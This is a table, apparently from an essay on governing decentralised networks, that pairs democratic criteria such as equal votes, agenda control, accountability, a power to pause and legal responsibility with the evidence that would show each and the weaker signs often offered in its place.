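| Effective participation | Records of members' proposals and objections that changed decisions, including some from small contributors | An open forum or chat channel |
| Equal votes | A published rule of one vote per member, with an independent check for duplicate identities | A large number of wallets taking part |
| Informed judgement | Plain explanations, costs and opposing arguments, published at least two weeks before ordinary votes | Public source code |
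| Control of the agenda | Ordinary members have put a question to a binding vote against the organisers' wishes | A vote on proposals that the organisers selected |
| Inclusion | A list of the groups that each kind of decision affects, and the vote or representative each group has | Permission for anyone to join, or to download the model |
| Accountability | Named officials whom members can question and dismiss, and at least one case in which members used that power or credibly threatened to | Published accounts or a voluntary reply to critics |
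| Power to stop harm | A tested pause that expires unless members renew it, held by people who can't also change the rules | A promise that owners would switch off if necessary |
| Legal responsibility | A registered body that people can sue, with insurance or reserves to pay them | The claim that the network is only software |
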